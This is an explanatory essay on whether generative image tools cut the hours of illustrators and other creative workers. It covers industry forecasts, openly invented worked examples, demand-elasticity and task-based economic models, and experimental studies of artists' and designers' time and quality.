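# Do generative image tools reduce the hours of creative work, or only change the work?

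## What would it mean for an image generator to save labour?

A generative image tool is software that produces or edits pictures or video from a text description, a reference image or both. Tools that could make a convincing picture from a sentence became publicly available in 2022, and illustrators, designers, advertising agencies and film studios now use them. These tools can produce a picture in seconds that an illustrator would spend days painting. This does not necessarily mean that people who make pictures for a living work fewer hours, and film-makers, software executives and artists disagree about whether they do, or will.

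### Who expects what

Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks Animation, made a well-known forecast at a conference in Singapore in November 2023. He recalled that a world-class animated film used to take 500 artists five years, and predicted that three years from then it would take less than a tenth of that. His exact words, quoted in Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%*, leave some room for interpretation. A tenth of the original 2,500 artist-years is 250, but if the team and the schedule each shrank by 90%, the film would need 50 artists for six months, or 25 artist-years.

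The three years ended in November 2026. In a new essay that September, Katzenberg stood by the forecast and predicted that lower costs would bring more films, according to Lang (2026) in *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation*. Lang adds that the essay contains little about how those gains would lead to work. Waxman (2026), in *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio*, quotes him as expecting more jobs too. Katzenberg has a stake in the answer, since he is planning an AI animation studio and his investment firm has backed a startup that makes AI tools for character animation.

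*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, which opened in Los Angeles on 4 December 2026, offers a rough test of the forecast. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) describes it as the first major cinema release of a fully AI-made feature. Its director, Zack London, says about 31 people worked 60-hour weeks for a year, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). If all 31 did so all year, they worked about 97,000 hours, or some 46 years of ordinary full-time work, roughly 2% of Katzenberg's old figure. But the film is a string of science-fiction vignettes, not a DreamWorks feature, so the comparison is weak evidence about the forecast.

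James Cameron, the director of *Avatar*, argued in an April 2025 podcast that the cost of films heavy with visual effects must be cut in half. No Film School's *James Cameron Wants to Cut Blockbuster Budgets in Half* quotes him as saying that this is not about laying off half the effects staff. He wants artists to finish each shot in half the time and then move on to other work. DT Next's *James Cameron on using AI* notes that he sits on the board of Stability AI, a company that makes image generators, but he also told CBS (2025) that he finds it "horrifying" to create a character and a performance with AI and no actor.

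His plan works only if there is other work to move on to. Suppose an effects company employs 100 artists who finish 1,000 shots a year. If they work twice as fast and studios order 2,000 shots, the labour cost of each shot halves and everyone keeps their job. If studios still order 1,000, the artists are idle for half the year, and the company probably won't keep paying them all for long.

Some working artists doubt that the tools free up any time. Joe Zadeh's article *The productivity paradox* (It's Nice That, 2025) argues that AI won't speed up creative work. Sanchit Sawaria, an art director in New York, told him that clients want everything sooner now that a tool can generate a video in 30 seconds, while his capacity to think about an idea has stayed the same. The artist Linda Dounia Rebeiz can now pursue five research questions at once, but "I'm not working less, I'm just working on more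 things". She also has new chores, such as setting up the software, dealing with overheated machines, and naming and filing large numbers of junk images. These accounts come from a handful of people and concern the length of their working week. Neither Sawaria nor Rebeiz says that a given picture takes longer than it used to, so the evidence is narrower than the article's argument.

Diana Colella, who runs the media and entertainment business of the software company Autodesk, is more concerned with how the saved time should be used. She thinks artists should be able to spend it experimenting, rather than simply having to produce more content (Dean, 2026, *Autodesk's Diana Colella asks the AI question nobody seems to be asking*). In an undated profile in The CEO Magazine, she also praises AI for letting artists tell stories faster and at lower cost. The two aims are compatible, but a studio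 that has bid for a job on the basis of that lower cost will find it hard to give artists the extra time. Autodesk's chief executive, Andrew Anagnost, said that same week that disruption had already arrived in animation and effects (Dean, 2026, *AI might kill humanity in 10 years*).

### What the tools do

In text-to-image generation, the basic function of these tools, the user types a description and gets a picture. Many of the tools use a diffusion model, a program trained on many millions of captioned pictures. During training, engineers add random speckle to each picture, and the model learns to predict which part of the result is speckle. To make a new picture, the software starts with only speckle and subtracts what the model predicts, step by step, with the user's description guiding each step. Some newer tools instead build a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence.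 Both methods involve chance, so the same description gives a different picture each time. Users therefore ask for several and choose among them.

Most tools can also edit part of a picture. The user marks an area, such as a badly drawn hand, and the software regenerates it to fit its surroundings. In many tools the user can instead type an instruction, such as "make the coat red", though other details may change too.

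Words can't describe a face or a drawing style exactly, so users can also give the tool reference pictures. These can show a style to copy, or a character who has to look the same on every page of a children's book. For a closer match, some users train a small add-on to the model on a set of their own drawings.

Video tools generate a sequence of frames and must also keep people and objects consistent from one frame to the next. They can start from text or a still picture. A film-maker typically generates many short clips, throws most of them away and edits the rest together.

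### One commission, stage by stage

A publisher needs a cover for a novel and hires a freelance illustrator. The publisher's art director starts with a brief that covers the book, the format, the deadline and where the title will go. The illustrator then looks for ideas by reading, collecting reference pictures and making small rough drawings. The art director picks one of the drawings, and the illustrator develops it into a sketch that settles the composition, the poses and the light.

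The next stage is rendering, in which the illustrator turns the settled sketch into a detailed picture. She then retouches and corrects this draft until it is good enough to publish, which can be called completion. She repairs an odd-looking hand, changes the heroine's eyes to the colour given in the novel, clears some sky for the title and prepares the file for the printer. Finally, the client asks for revisions, and if these are big enough, everyone has to go back to the sketch.

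An image generator is most impressive at rendering, but it can also help with ideas and some repairs. It can't find out what the art director has failed to mention, and someone has to check its images for mistakes in details such as the eyes. The table gives invented but plausible hours for the cover, with and without a tool.

| Stage | By hand | With an image tool |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1 | 1 |
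| Ideas | 3 | 2 |
| Sketch | 3 | 2 |
| Rendering, including choosing among results | 9 | 2 |
| Completion | 2 | 4 |
| Client revisions | 2 | 3 |
| All stages | 20 | 14 |

### Three quantities that people confuse

The bottom row shows the hours per piece, meaning all the human working time that goes into one finished work, including briefing, selection and corrections. That total falls here by 30%. Rendering time alone falls by 78%, but that figure leaves out the rest of the work.

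Total hours are the hours per piece multiplied by the number of pieces that people are paid to make. Suppose the illustrator used to paint eight covers a month, which took 160 hours. With the tool she charges less, more publishers can afford her, and she sells twelve. Twelve covers at 14 hours each take 168 hours, so she works longer than before even though each cover takes less time. If orders had stayed at eight, she would have had only 112 hours of paid work and might well have struggled to pay her rent.

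The task mix is how her working time divides among planning, drawing, selecting, correcting and dealing with clients. Rendering has fallen from 45% of her hours to about 14%, while completion and revisions together have risen from 20% to 50%. This shift could happen whether her total hours rose, fell or stayed the same. So even if an artist is right that the job has changed beyond recognition, we may not be able to tell from that whether it takes fewer hours.

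Several of the opposing positions are compatible once we distinguish hours per piece from total hours. Katzenberg forecast a fall in hours per piece. Cameron hopes for the same fall with total hours unchanged, and Rebeiz reports something like that from her own practice.

Total hours can also fall across a trade without falling for the people still working in it. If half of all illustrators lost their commissions and the other half worked as long as before, interviews with working illustrators would show no reduction, because the interviews would leave out everyone who had lost their work.

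### Why quality has to stay fixed

It is easy to cut the hours per piece by making something worse, with or without AI. TechRadar's *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks* reviews *Hell Grind*, which a small team made. The reviewer thought the action and effects worked but found the characters synthetic. Two weeks would be a huge saving over Katzenberg's five years if the two films were the same sort of product, but by the reviewer's account they aren't. "High-quality" therefore needs a definition before anyone counts the hours saved. For example, it could mean that a client accepts the work for publication, or that judges who don't know how it was made rate it as highly as work made by hand.

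The time a tool saves can also go into improving quality. *Jeffrey Katzenberg Warns Resisting AI Advancement Is Risking Irrelevance* (Knapp, 2026) quotes Katzenberg's essay, in which he recalls animators rebuilding one second of film for the tenth time because the ninth version wasn't quite right. If a tool halves the work in each version, the director can have the tenth version sooner or ask for twenty. If the director asks for twenty, the hours per piece stay the same, and the film may well be better. Colella is asking for more or less this outcome, but a study that measured only hours would count it as a failure of the tool.

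An experiment can hold quality constant by giving everyone the same target. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 designers of apps and websites and 50 product managers, who decide what such products should do. They gave a randomly chosen half of each group access to Figma Make, a tool that changes a design in response to typed requests. Everyone had the same three tasks on a mock social media app: convert it to dark mode, add an item to a menu, and build a comment panel that opens with a click. A moderator stopped the clock only after checking that the result matched a reference picture.

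Among the people who finished the tasks, those with the tool took about 20% less time. Most of that saving came from the product managers. The professional designers showed no statistically significant saving overall, and gained time only on the most complex task. Figma employs all four authors and sells the tool, which if anything makes the weak result for designers more believable. Counting only finishers is a bigger concern. The 20% is too low if the tool helped slow participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, because the finishers with the tool then include more slow people, and too high if it made slow participants give up. Participants also worked from a target picture, so the test left out the brief, the ideas and the client's changes of mind, and it covered interface design rather than illustration.

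### Measuring a saving outside the laboratory

No experiment of this kind can measure total hours, because nobody can give image generators to a random half of the world's publishers and count the covers they order. To estimate the tools' effect on paid work, economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. The figures below, again invented, are paid hours per week before and after the tools arrived.

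| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrators | 30 | 24 | −6 |
| Event photographers | 28 | 26 | −2 |

The illustrators lost six hours of work a week, but the photographers also lost two, perhaps because the economy was weak. Generated images can't replace photographs of a client's wedding, so the tools are unlikely to explain the photographers' loss. A before-and-after comparison of the illustrators alone would attribute all six hours to the tools. Subtracting the photographers' change gives −6 − (−2) = −4, so the estimated effect of the tools is a loss of four hours a week.

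The estimate depends on the assumption that illustrators would also have lost two hours without the tools. Economists call this parallel trends. They can't test it directly, but they can check whether the two groups' hours rose and fell together in earlier years. The estimate will also be wrong if the tools indirectly affect the comparison group. For instance, illustrators who run short of work might start photographing weddings and take hours from the photographers, in which case the true loss among illustrators is more than four hours.

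Many claims about time saved rest on asking users, which is weaker evidence than a log of hours. A user has to remember how long the job took and guess how long it would have taken without the tool. The memory is unreliable because users remember a picture that appeared in twenty seconds better than the forty they discarded before it. Watching a machine work also feels easier than painting, and users may mistake ease for speed. Such estimates can be far off. In a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues, experienced software developers took 19% longer over their tasks with AI tools, but afterwards estimated that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

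A log of hours avoids errors of memory, provided that it covers the briefing and the corrections as well as the generating, but it does not show how long the work would have taken without the tool. *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026) reports that the film-maker Kévin Mendiboure made his short film *Catacombs* with 3,229 AI generations in 242 hours. He had had the idea for ten years but could not make the film, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 242 hours.

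## How can each picture take less time while total hours stay the same?

If an illustration takes 40 hours by hand, 24 of them for rendering, an image tool that makes rendering ten times faster cuts that stage to 2.4 hours. The other 16 hours, spent on the brief, the ideas, the sketch, the corrections and the client, stay the same. If the illustrator also spends six hours choosing among the tool's pictures and repairing the one she picks, the job takes 24.4 hours, 39% less than by hand.

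Her total hours over a year then depend on how many more pictures people order at a lower price, and on whether she or her clients use the time saved to improve each picture.

### One fast stage in a longer job

The general formula for the hours per piece is:

new time as a share of old = (1 − s) + s/a + c

Here s is the share of the old time spent on the stage that became faster, a is how many times faster that stage now is, and c is the new work as a share of the old time. In the example, s is 0.6, a is 10 and c is 6/40, or 0.15, so the new time is 0.4 + 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.61 of the old. Without c, the formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster.

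Even if rendering became instant, the job would still take 22 hours, because the tool doesn't speed up the rest of the work. Making rendering a hundred times faster instead of ten times saves only another 2.2 hours, while halving the time spent selecting and repairing would save three. An illustrator who already has a fast tool therefore gains more from one that draws hands correctly than from a faster one. The tool takes 21.6 hours off rendering, so if selecting and repairing take that long, it saves no time overall.

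The size of c depends partly on the order of the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps in which a worker checks only the final output of each unbroken run of AI steps. The check takes the same effort however long the run is. If an illustrator uses a tool for the ideas and the rendering but draws the sketch in between herself, she has two outputs to check. If the tool does the sketch as well, she has only one, so she might hand over the sketch even though she draws it better than the tool does. But longer runs fail more often. If each of three steps comes out right nine times in ten, all three come out right only 73% of the time.

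Demirer and colleagues found that AI use does cluster in neighbouring steps in ordered lists of tasks. The lists cover business processes and occupations in general, and a language model put some of them in order, so they are only indirect evidence about illustration. But the mechanism seems plausible there. An illustrator who insists on controlling the composition will keep stepping in at the sketch, which breaks up the run of AI steps, and she will spend more time checking as a result.

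### From hours per piece to total hours

Suppose the hours and the price per piece both fall to a fraction k of their old values. The price elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. If e is the same at every price, the number of pieces ordered changes by a factor of k^(−e). Each piece takes k times as long as before, so total hours change by a factor of k × k^(−e), or k^(1 − e).

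In a market where buyers used to order 100 of these illustrations a year, or 4,000 hours of work, k = 0.61 gives the following results.

| Elasticity | Orders a year | Total hours | Change in total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 128 | 3,120 | −22% |
| 1 | 164 | 4,000 | none |
| 2 | 269 | 6,560 | +64% |

In the middle row, a 39% price cut raises orders by 64% rather than 39% because it works like a long series of 1% cuts, each of which adds about 1% to a growing number of orders.

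If the hourly rate stays the same and the price covers only labour, total hours equal total spending on illustration divided by that rate, so hours rise and fall with spending. An elasticity of one is the dividing line because, when the price per picture falls, clients spend more in total if elasticity is above one and less if it is below one. Only measured prices and orders can show which row is closest to the truth.

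Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the same rule for a whole industry. In his model, price equals the wage divided by output per hour, and a 1% rise in output per hour changes employment by (e − 1)%.

### What breaks the rule

The rule holds only if the price falls in proportion to the hours, as competition ensures in Bessen's model. An illustrator with loyal clients might keep her old price instead. Her clients would then order no more than before, and she would do the same jobs for the same income in 39% fewer hours, until a rival with the same tool offered to do them for less.

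Labour is also only part of the price. Suppose 30% of what the illustrator charges covers software, equipment and rent, and these costs don't change. A 39% cut in hours per picture then lowers the price by only 27%. With an elasticity of one, total hours would fall by about 16%. Keeping them level would require an elasticity of about 1.55.

Prices can also fall when a job takes as many hours as before. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) studies Bangladeshi freelancers who find work through online platforms. One of them, Israt Jahan, says that clients offer her less for a design and explain, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients can get the discount without using AI. If the price of a 40-hour job falls by 39% and the job still takes 40 hours, an elasticity of 0.5 means 28% more orders, 28% more hours and 22% less income. Only three participants described such price pressure directly,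 so the study is evidence that it happens, but not of how often.

The rule also depends on people still doing the rest of the job. Bessen points out that demand stops mattering for employment once machines do everything, which he thinks has been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he finds only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation.

A buyer can replace the artist well before that point by doing the remaining work himself. *Flattening Supply Chains* (Ali, Immorlica and colleagues, 2025) models a creator whose audience can use the same tool. She makes a work once and many people pay a fixed fee for it, so she can afford better quality than any of them could alone. But if production gets cheap enough, they all prefer to make their own. Her orders then drop to zero, which can't happen in a model with constant elasticity.

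That result depends heavily on the fixed fee. When Ali and colleagues let the creator charge more for better work, she can survive at any level of cost, as long as the charge doesn't rise too steeply with quality. A commissioned illustrator negotiates her price, so she is probably safer than the creator in the basic model. I expect the danger to be greatest for simple jobs, such as a picture to go with a blog post. If a marketing assistant makes that picture, the assistant is paid for the time instead of an illustrator.

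Finally, k^(1 − e) compares a market before the tool with the same market after everyone has adjusted, and leaves out the time in between. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) notes that most theories of automation share this limitation. People who lose work may spend months unemployed or find that they have the wrong skills for the jobs on offer. Even with an elasticity of two, an illustrator may be unable to pay her rent until the new orders arrive.

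### Spending the saving on a better picture

Total hours can also stay the same without new orders or a change in price if the client asks for more versions, like the film director who wants twenty instead of ten. In the worked example, three more versions at 5.2 hours each would use up the 15.6 hours that the tool freed. If extra versions take up only half of those hours, the job takes 32.2 hours and k is about 0.8 instead of 0.61. Computer animation studios did something similar when they used faster machines to make more elaborate frames.

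Creators have a good economic reason to raise quality when quality gets cheaper. In one version of Ali and colleagues' model, the cost of a work rises with the square of its quality. Someone making a picture for her own use would respond to a 39% fall in costs by raising its quality by 64%, and would spend 64% more on it than before. A creator who collects a fixed fee raises quality by less, since her customers pay her no more for it.

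AI tools can also give illustrators less reason to put the saved hours back into their work. In an experiment with professional illustrators by Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), AI help flattened the curve of quality against time spent. Quality rose quickly in the early hours but little in the later ones, and many of the illustrators chose to save time at the expense of final quality.

Some artists will put the saved hours back into the work because they enjoy it. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, models workers who give unpaid time to tasks they enjoy. Two jobs can then have the same payroll but different hours and task mixes. An employer can set a minimum of paid time for a task but can't stop a worker from adding to it, and Gans shows that this gives employers an additional motive to automate the tasks that workers like too much. In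 illustration, an art director might want the tool to do the rendering because the illustrator enjoys it enough to paint all weekend. A freelancer on a fixed fee could also use the saved time to paint the parts she cares about, and her invoices would stay the same.

### Lost tasks and new tasks

Economists often analyse automation by dividing production into tasks and asking whether people or machines do each one. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out the best-known version. In this version, automation displaces people from some tasks, but it also makes production cheaper, which can increase the demand for what people still do. New technology also creates tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, which brings labour back into production. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

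In the worked example, the displacement is the 21.6 hours that the tool took off rendering. The productivity effect appears as extra orders, although clients who save money on pictures may spend it on something else, in which case the new work goes to other people. Only some of the six hours of selecting and repairing count as new tasks. Repairing a malformed hand makes up for a flaw in the tool, and a better tool would remove the need for it. Keeping one character consistent across thousands of generated pictures, for a comic that nobody could have afforded to draw, is closer to what Acemoglu and Restrepo mean by a new task.

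Displacement can be large even when the productivity effect is small. Suppose the illustrator earns $20 an hour, so 24 hours of rendering cost $480, and a company replaces all of it with a service that costs $450. The whole job becomes less than 4% cheaper, so orders barely rise, but the illustrator loses 24 hours of work. Generating an image usually costs far less than $450, but this outcome is more likely when somebody other than the illustrator must spend many hours checking a cheap image.

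Software companies like to say that their tools augment artists instead of replacing them. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) argue that "augment" can refer to two changes with different effects on pay. A tool that makes people faster at tasks they keep can lower their pay if demand for those tasks is inelastic, whereas new tasks raise the pay of the people who do them.

They also estimate the size of each effect, using data from 1980 to 2016 on 500 groups of US workers, defined by characteristics such as age and education. A group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation saw hours per person fall by 8.2% and wages by 12%, relative to other groups. A group with 10% additional new tasks saw hours rise by 26% and wages by 8.5%. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that about 3% additional new tasks would make up for the hours lost when automation takes 10% of the old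 ones. But the estimates compare groups, so they don't show whether technology raised or lowered hours overall, and none of the groups consists of illustrators.

Under the task-based account, total hours in illustration fall unless new orders and new tasks make up for the lost rendering work, which they may not. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before their paper partly to faster displacement of workers by automation and weaker reinstatement through new tasks.

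### When everyone has enough pictures

Total hours depend on the elasticity of demand, which probably won't stay constant. Bessen explains that people value some uses of a product more than others. A first set of clothes is worth a lot to its owner, while cloth curtains are worth buying only if cloth is cheap. When the price is high, most uses are too expensive, so a price cut brings in many new ones. When the price is low, people have already bought most of what they want, so a further cut adds little demand.

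Bessen's estimates for US industries fit this pattern. The price elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more workers. Production employment in broadwoven textiles later fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, although imports explain some of that. Bessen calls the elasticities "very rough", and they depend on an assumed distribution of values and ignore substitutes such as other fabrics. I find the general pattern more convincing than the individual numbers.

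The same thing can happen in illustration. Imagine 1,000 possible pictures a year, with their values to buyers spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. Illustrators charge $20 an hour, and each new generation of tools cuts the hours per picture by 39%.

| Hours per piece | Price | Pictures sold | Elasticity | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $800 | 200 | 4.0 | 8,000 |
| 24.4 | $488 | 512 | 0.95 | 12,500 |
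| 14.9 | $298 | 702 | 0.42 | 10,500 |
| 9.1 | $182 | 818 | 0.22 | 7,400 |

The first generation of tools raises total hours by more than half, but the third brings them below where they started. Someone who studied only the first generation would wrongly expect the next two to create work for illustrators as well.

Different parts of the trade may already be at different points in this table. Nearly all novels from established publishers have a cover, and each needs only one. The cover is also a small part of the cost of publishing. If it accounts for 5%, a 39% discount makes the book about 2% cheaper to produce, which won't lead anyone to publish many more books. I expect total hours on these covers to fall straight away. Self-published authors, small game developers and local cafés have often gone without custom pictures because they couldn't afford them, so their demand should be more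 elastic. But buyers with small budgets are also the most likely to settle for pictures they generate themselves instead of hiring an illustrator.

### When the stages depend on one another

So far, faster rendering has not improved the sketch, and a picture with a dull composition is still dull even if its finish is superb. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of production in which one weak part lowers the value of everything else. He named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The value of the product is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together.

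In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas works through the algebra. As an example, suppose an illustrator spends eight hours on each of five stages of a picture. A tool takes over rendering, and she divides the eight hours saved equally among the other four stages, so each gets ten. The model assumes that quality is proportional to time, so each of those stages becomes 25% better. If the tool renders as well as she did, the picture becomes 1.25^4, or 2.44, times as good. Even if the tool rendered only 41% as well, the picture would be no worse than before.

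Those numbers are surely too optimistic, because two more hours on a brief won't make it 25% better. The direction of the effect is more believable, and it gives the illustrator a reason to put her saved time into ideas and composition. Her pay per hour may well rise, since her remaining work matters more to the result. But the model can't be used to predict whether she will work less, because it fixes her total hours and varies only how she divides them. Gans says in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that productivity gains don't automatically bring shorter hours.

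Making each illustrator more valuable doesn't necessarily increase the number of illustrators. Imas points out that the number still depends on demand elasticity, as it did in the simpler model.

The O-ring model also helps identify who is at risk. Imas argues that employers have most to gain from automating jobs with few tasks, because automating the last remaining task saves the whole wage. A colourist at a comics publisher who only colours other people's drawings is in more danger than a freelancer who also deals with the client, develops the ideas and draws the sketch. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a senior job can survive while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. Gans and Goldfarb expect adoption to come in jumps, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. A studio might therefore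 change little for years and then reorganise all its work.

The freelancer's protection depends on how hard it is to split up her job. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) distinguish jobs whose tasks an employer can easily separate from jobs whose tasks belong together. In the first kind, AI takes over some tasks and leaves the person with a narrower job, which reduces the demand for labour if product demand is inelastic enough. In the second, AI helps the worker without replacing her. Illustration could be either kind. A publisher could split the job by generating a cover and paying a retoucher for two hours to repair it. But Lamia Siddiqua, a graphic designer in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, says that many clients now generate an idea with AI and send it to her as the brief, which she then has to redo "in our own way".

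## Do illustrators work faster or better with an image generator?

The best estimate of how much time an image generator saves illustrators comes from an experiment in China by Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*. They asked 219 artists to draw two pictures each, with a limit of 150 minutes per picture, and gave most of them an image generator for the second. Access to the tool cut the average time by 24 minutes, and on average the pictures were about as good as those made without it. Much larger savings have been reported for some individual projects. For example, the picture book in *Beyond Generation* (2026) took 320.4 hours, compared with 2,162.8 by conventional methods.

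### How the experiment worked

The artists illustrated passages from well-known novels. Everyone drew the first picture without AI. For the second, 168 randomly chosen artists could use Tiamat, a Chinese text-to-image tool comparable to Midjourney, while the other 51 again worked without AI. Practice or fatigue may change how fast people draw a second picture, so the researchers compared the change from first to second picture between the two groups (a difference-in-differences estimate).

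The artists worked in their own studios or classrooms in August and September 2024, and drew both pictures on the same day. Each received 100 yuan, and the best eight pictures in each round won prizes of 2,000 to 10,000 yuan. The artists recorded their screens or filmed their desks, and the researchers took snapshots from the recordings at 15-minute intervals. Twelve experts scored the snapshots and finished pictures from 0 to 100. At least five experts scored each image, without knowing who had made it or whether AI was involved. No expert saw more than one stage of the same picture, so scores couldn't be influenced by seeing other versions.

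The paper calls the participants professional illustrators, but many were students. The participants averaged 23 years of age and a little over two years of work experience, and only about a quarter had ever held a full-time job in art or design. The results may not hold for illustrators with twenty years of practice.

### The quality curve

Chen and colleagues used the snapshots to plot picture quality against time spent. Without AI, quality rose steadily and then more slowly, with measurable gains up to about two hours. With AI, the average picture scored 53 points after 15 minutes, a level that took an hour without it. Quality then levelled off, and the researchers detected no further improvement after the first hour.

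As a result, the tool's advantage shrank as the session went on. It was no longer statistically significant after 90 minutes, or among artists who worked the full 150 minutes. The researchers attribute this to the tool supplying a detailed picture at once. The artist is then left to adjust details and try other ideas, which doesn't reliably improve the picture. When an artist draws by hand, much of the improvement comes from adding detail, so nearly every additional 15 minutes makes the picture better.

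The late part of the curve is less certain, because many artists with the tool had already stopped by then, and only 146 of the 219 provided usable recordings. The pattern held when the researchers compared each artist's two pictures, and also when they assumed that anyone who stopped would have stayed at their last score.

The curve also shows that the time saved depends on the quality required, so a single percentage can mislead. The tool cuts the time needed to reach 53 points out of 100 by 75%, but that score is hardly high-quality work. The quality of pictures made with the tool levelled off after about an hour, and artists working by hand seem to have caught up after 90 to 150 minutes, although a difference too small to detect may remain. That implies a saving of between a third and 60% at that level of quality. The experiment gives no evidence of a saving for work above that level.

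### How large was the saving?

The paper plots the average times in a chart without stating them, so the percentage saved has to be estimated. In an undated newspaper-style column in *Super 80/20 Rule*, Li and Gong write that artists without AI usually spent 20 to 40 minutes thinking and then nearly two hours on the picture. If they averaged about 140 minutes, the 24 minutes saved with the tool would be 17%. The true figure is unlikely to be much below 16%, the saving if everyone had used the full 150 minutes.

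The 24-minute saving is an average over everyone who had access, including the 21% who never used the tool. If access made no difference to those people, the others saved about 30 minutes, or 22%. The average also combines two large groups of artists who had the tool. One stopped at around 60 minutes, while the other worked up to the time limit, as most artists did without the tool.

A 17% saving makes k equal to 0.83 in the formula from the previous section. If prices fell in proportion, total hours would fall by 9% with an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 20% with an elasticity of two. Both changes are much smaller than in the earlier example, where k was 0.61.

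The time limit may have hidden a larger saving. An artist who would have needed 200 minutes by hand and 110 with the tool saves 90 minutes, but the experiment would record only 40, because it stopped her first picture at 150. But a real book cover takes days, and an illustrator may spend many of those hours on the late refinements where the tool helped least. The experiment also had no client to ask for changes. The percentage of time saved on a whole commission could therefore be higher or lower. The recorded times also leave out the 30 minutes of instruction the artists received before using the tool, although a working illustrator would need that only once.

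### Did the artists lose motivation?

Chen and colleagues attribute the early stopping to weaker motivation. But an artist with unchanged standards might also stop early, as the following curves illustrate. The scores are invented, except for the two 53s.

| Minutes worked | Score by hand | Score with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 53 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 45 | 43 | 65 |
| 60 | 53 | 67 |
| 75 | 60 | 69 |
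| 90 | 65 | 71 |
| 105 | 69 | 72 |
| 120 | 72 | 73 |
| 135 | 74 | 74 |
| 150 | 75 | 75 |

Suppose an artist stops working on a picture when another 15 minutes would add fewer than three points to its quality score. By hand, she stops after 120 minutes with a score of 72. With an image generator, she stops after 45 minutes with a score of 65. She saves 75 minutes and the picture scores seven points lower, although she values each point as much as before. If her client insisted on a score of 72, she would need 105 minutes with the tool and would save only 15.

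The experiment suggests that real artists behaved roughly like this. An artist was about three percentage points more likely to stop when the previous 15 minutes had brought ten points less improvement. That figure was the same with and without the tool, and the researchers conclude that the artists' willingness to trade time for quality was stable. By "motivation" they mean something close to the reward for further effort, which did fall. HKU Bulletin's *Artists' Dilemma* (2026), a university magazine article about the research, calls the early stopping "a rational trade-off", and Li and Gong also call it rational.

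The estimates don't fully rule out the other reading. When the last quarter of an hour had brought no improvement, the estimated chance of stopping was about 17% with the tool, compared with 10% for the same group's first picture. Among artists who never had the tool, it rose only from 11% to 12%. These estimates are imprecise, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, artists using the tool stopped a little sooner at the same rate of progress, perhaps because the picture was already good, or because they cared less about one they hadn't painted themselves.

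With eight prizes for 219 artists, most also risked very little by finishing early. A freelancer whose client can refuse to pay has more reason to keep working.

The paper reports that 36% of the artists produced a worse picture with the tool than without it, which the researchers attribute to lost motivation outweighing the tool's benefits. The figure is weak evidence of harm, because an artist's scores vary from picture to picture anyway. In the group without AI, the correlation between the first and second scores was only 0.43, where 1 would mean that the first score predicted the second perfectly. If the tool, practice and tiredness all had no effect, about half of the artists would have done worse the second time.

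Most of the artists who scored lower also spent less time, but this is only weak evidence that the two are linked. Of all the artists, 77% spent less time, 36% scored lower, and 30% did both. If the two were unrelated, 28% would still have done both.

Average quality, a more informative measure, rose by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores are spread). The p-value of 0.25 means that a difference at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if the tool had no effect. The true change could plausibly be anywhere from a small drop to a moderate improvement.

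In Chen and colleagues' data, the time spent splits into two groups, but the final quality scores cluster around a single peak, with plenty of work in the middle. The scores therefore don't support their warning of a "hollowing out of the middle", in which companies must choose between excellent work and work that is just good enough.

### Designers who took longer

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* describes two other experiments, which found that image tools can make skilled people slower. Participants first developed ideas for a poster or an advertisement, then turned one idea into a finished design. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups, which had an image generator for the ideas, the production, both or neither.

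In the first experiment, 192 university students designed a poster promoting a rural county in China, some of them using an early version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Design students who had the tool only for production took 57% longer than design students without it, and expert judges saw no significant gain in creativity. Students of other subjects took no longer when they used the tool at that stage, and their posters were more creative.

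The second experiment involved 120 working designers in a real competition to advertise a farm product. Those with an image generator used Midjourney 6.1, a much better tool. The table shows the difference in minutes between them and the designers who had no tool.

| Tool available for | Ideas | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas only | +12.0 | −1.0 |
| Production only | −0.3 | +14.6 |
| Both | +12.6 | +6.5 |

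Only the two increases in the ideas column and the 14.6 minutes are statistically significant. No group shows any sign of an overall saving.

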